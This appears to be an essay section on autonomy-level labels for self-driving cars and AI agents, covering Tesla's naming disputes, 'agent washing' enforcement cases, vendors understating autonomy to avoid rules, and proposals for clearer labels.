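The usual defence of coarse labels is that people need some shared categories to discuss a technology. Although it criticises the driving levels, an essay in Technology and Society accepts that the public needs ways to describe and compare new technologies and to keep their risks in mind. Coarse labels can do this without describing everything. A buyer who wants to rule out agents that email customers unsupervised doesn't need to know an agent's payment limit, and a designer who needs it can find it in the technical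 documents.

But a scale can give people a false impression. *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Stayton and Stilgoe, 2020) argues that the driving levels began as an aid to engineers but now benefit developers far more than the public. A blog post, *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, argues that numbering the levels encouraged carmakers to see driver assistance as a step towards driverless cars. Its author urged SAE International to add a statement that the numbers are not an ordering, and considers the resulting statement welcome but insufficient. It does seem insufficient, because most people who see "Level 2" will never read the standard.

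Miller's objection is strongest when someone has to act on the label. An engineer about to leave an agent running needs to know what it will do next, and can't tell that from "L4" alone. When the label is used to sort products into groups, the loss of detail matters less than whether the vendor chose the label honestly.

### Tesla and the overstatement of autonomy

Autonomy-washing means describing a product as more autonomous than it is, or describing its autonomy in a way meant to mislead. The word follows "autonowashing", which driver-assistance researcher Liza Dixon proposed in *Autonowashing* (2020) by analogy with greenwashing. According to Gizmodo, Dixon uses it for the gap between how marketing and the media present vehicle automation and what the technology can do, including how much supervision it needs. Dixon argues that such descriptions affect how people see a system and later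 how they use it, so the harm continues after the sale.

In the best-known case, Tesla called its Level 2 driver assistance "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Its website also stated that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that both names were misleading and violated state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

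According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge found that the name "Autopilot" used ambiguity to mislead but was not plainly false. A reasonable person could take it to mean that the car didn't need constant attention. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false", though Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally.

Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by changing its marketing. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that the company stopped using "Autopilot" in California. It had already changed the other name at issue to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla also sued to reverse the false advertising ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved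 consumers were confused.

In October 2026 Tesla began calling "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, but kept the old name in the United States. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) links the change to Tesla's efforts to get the system approved across Europe. Germany had called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

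In a separate lawsuit, Tesla customers allege that the company misled them by claiming that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. A federal appeals court ruled in October that they couldn't sue as a class because there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. The ruling didn't decide whether the advertising was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). If every buyer had to see the same official label before paying, it would be easier to hold a company to what the label promised.

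### What drivers infer from a name

Tesla's argument that nobody proved confusion is hard to reconcile with survey evidence. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers about five Level 2 systems. Each driver heard two of the systems' names, without the brand or any description, and judged whether various behaviours would be safe while the system was on. For every behaviour in the survey, "Autopilot" led more drivers to consider it safe than any other name did.

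*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the US road safety institute IIHS, reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for the other system names. For taking a nap, the figures were 6% and 3%.

The survey measured what people inferred from a name alone, and few of them had used such a system. Owners also have a manual and warnings from the car, so these percentages don't show how many owners would let go of the wheel. But Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, interpreted the company's own poll in the DMV case as showing that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

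Names without "pilot" didn't eliminate the problem either. "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Driving Assistant Plus" describe the system as help for a driver, yet a substantial minority of people misjudged what these Level 2 systems require. A more modest name helps, but people still need an explanation of what they have to do.

### Agent washing

AI companies have a similar incentive to exaggerate. In *Agent Washing*, Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel use the term to mean calling ordinary automation "agentic" or overstating how independent, reliable or profitable an agent is. The three lawyers, who advise companies on what to tell investors, point out that "agent" can mean anything from a chatbot that makes one call to another program to a system that plans and acts across a whole business.

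Under their practical rule, nobody should market a function as autonomous if the agent needs approval before it contacts anyone outside the company. Once the billing company required approval for the agent's emails, the claim "our agent writes to your customers by itself" would be false, even though the agent did all the writing.

US regulators have acted against exaggerated claims about AI, but rarely over the level of autonomy itself. In August 2025, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, sued Air AI, which had claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff. DLA Piper (2025) suggested this might be the first consumer protection case about the marketing of agentic AI, but most of the charges concerned promises about earnings and refunds. The settlement in March 2026 banned Air AI from selling business opportunities and included an $18 million judgment.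 According to the FTC, its operators had to pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford the rest.

A case from January 2025 is closer to autonomy-washing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acted against Presto Automation over an AI product that took restaurant orders. People had to step in far more often than the company's statements suggested. The settlement included no fine.

DLA Piper counted 12 FTC cases about exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and August 2025. Its *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) reports only one more by May 2026. Seven of the last eight cases involved claims made to businesses, the main buyers of agents like the one in the billing case.

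The FTC can pursue whoever wrote the claim as well as whoever repeated it. Holland & Knight (2026) describe several recent actions in which the agency also charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing materials to other companies. An agent's developer might therefore be liable for a misleading autonomy label that its customers passed on in good faith.

### Understating autonomy to avoid a rule

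A company may also want to make its product sound less autonomous, especially if a higher level brings legal duties. Electrek accuses Tesla of wanting to advertise its systems as autonomous while having regulators treat them as driver assistance.

Companies use "Level 2+" for advanced driver assistance, but SAE J3016 has no such level. The term lets them suggest progress to customers while still presenting the system to regulators as Level 2. If the driver has to supervise at all times, the system is at Level 2, and the plus adds nothing about the driver's role. If the manufacturer designed it so that the driver can stop watching the road, it is at Level 3, and "2+" understates its level.

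Suppose a law required outside testing for AI agents at L4 or above but didn't specify an aggregation rule. The billing agent's vendor could report the lowest level, L1, or the average of the consequential steps, 3.3. If the regulator insisted on averaging all the steps, the vendor could split the migration in two and report 3.8 instead of 4.1. It could also have the agent ask one question about preferences at the start of each job and call the result L3. Interface's proposal to shift liability towards developers at Levels 4 and 5 would create the same incentive to report a lower level.

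To prevent this, the law could use the highest level among an agent's consequential actions and define which actions count as consequential. The billing agent would then need testing because of its emails, no matter how its vendor counted the other steps. Some vendors would respond by adding an approval gate, which may be what the legislators wanted. Others might add a gate that users approve without checking, so the regulator would need to look at how people use it.

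A company can also understate an agent's autonomy by exaggerating human control. Chandrasekhar and colleagues' definition of agent washing includes presenting an agent as more controlled or predictable than it is. For example, if a company's reviewers approved hundreds of messages without reading them, the claim "A person approves every message" would be literally true but would mislead customers.

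Companies sometimes describe a product differently to customers and regulators. Lee and colleagues found three surgical robots whose websites advertised machine learning that didn't appear in their FDA summaries. The researchers didn't investigate why, and there may be innocent explanations, such as features added later. Requiring the same description in both places would make discrepancies easier to notice.

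### Designing a better label

There are several ways to give readers more than one number. Each of these labels describes the billing agent in its original configuration:

| Remedy | Label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name the unit | L5 for writing to customers | The vendor can pick a flattering unit |
| Publish a range | L1–L5 | It covers the whole scale |
| Give a short profile | Planning L3, code L5, customer records L1, releases L4, customer messages L5 | The reader has to know the scale |
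| Use plain language | Emails customers without asking. Asks before releasing software. Doesn't change live customer records itself. | It is longer, and harder to compare across products |

Naming the unit alongside the level is the easiest improvement and would have prevented some of the confusion about surgical robots. "Level 3 for hair extraction" is hard to mistake for a claim about suturing. Labels would also need a rule about which unit to name, or a vendor could advertise "L1 for customer records" and leave out the level for emails.

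A range is worth publishing when it is narrow. The AI Agent Index rates a browser agent L4–L5, which is enough for users to know that the agent will rarely consult them. But a reader can't tell from a range alone why it spans more than one level.

A short profile preserves more information than a single label, but other people may still reduce it to one number. A 2017 technical report on medical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, recommended describing autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that surgical researchers later simplified this into a single scale from 0 to 5. A company that publishes a profile should therefore expect reporters and salespeople to quote one number from it, and should choose a sensible one for them.

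People can check a description written in plain language. A single customer email sent without approval would disprove the claim that an agent "asks before emailing customers", while a dispute about whether the agent is "L3" could turn into an argument about the scale. Chandrasekhar and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders can compare a specific claim, such as that an agent "reviews contracts", with what the agent does. SAE International moved toward plain language in 2026 with its new descriptions of the driving levels.

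The most practical label for the billing agent would probably combine two of these. It could begin with the highest level among the consequential tasks, "L5 for writing to customers", and then give the three plain sentences. A reporter could quote the beginning, and a buyer could compare the sentences with a competitor's. The sentences would also reflect changes that don't affect the highest level. For example, if the company let the agent run migrations unattended, the last sentence would have to change, but the label would still begin with L5.

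Testing could show whether readers understand such a label, and the driving studies provide a model. In a second experiment, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a car's dashboard and asked whether its cruise control and lane centring were active. Half had received a short introduction to the icons. Most of the others struggled to tell when lane centring was off. Many of those with the introduction could tell, but often couldn't explain why. Recognising a symbol is therefore not enough to show that someone understands the situation.

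A test of agent labels could borrow from both studies. Researchers could show some buyers "L5", others the profile and others the plain sentences, then ask what they expect the agent to do, such as whether it would email a customer without asking or change a customer's record. They should include people who have never seen the scale, since a public label is meant for them. Asking whether the label seems clear would be much less useful, because someone who wrongly believes that a person checks every email may still find it clear.
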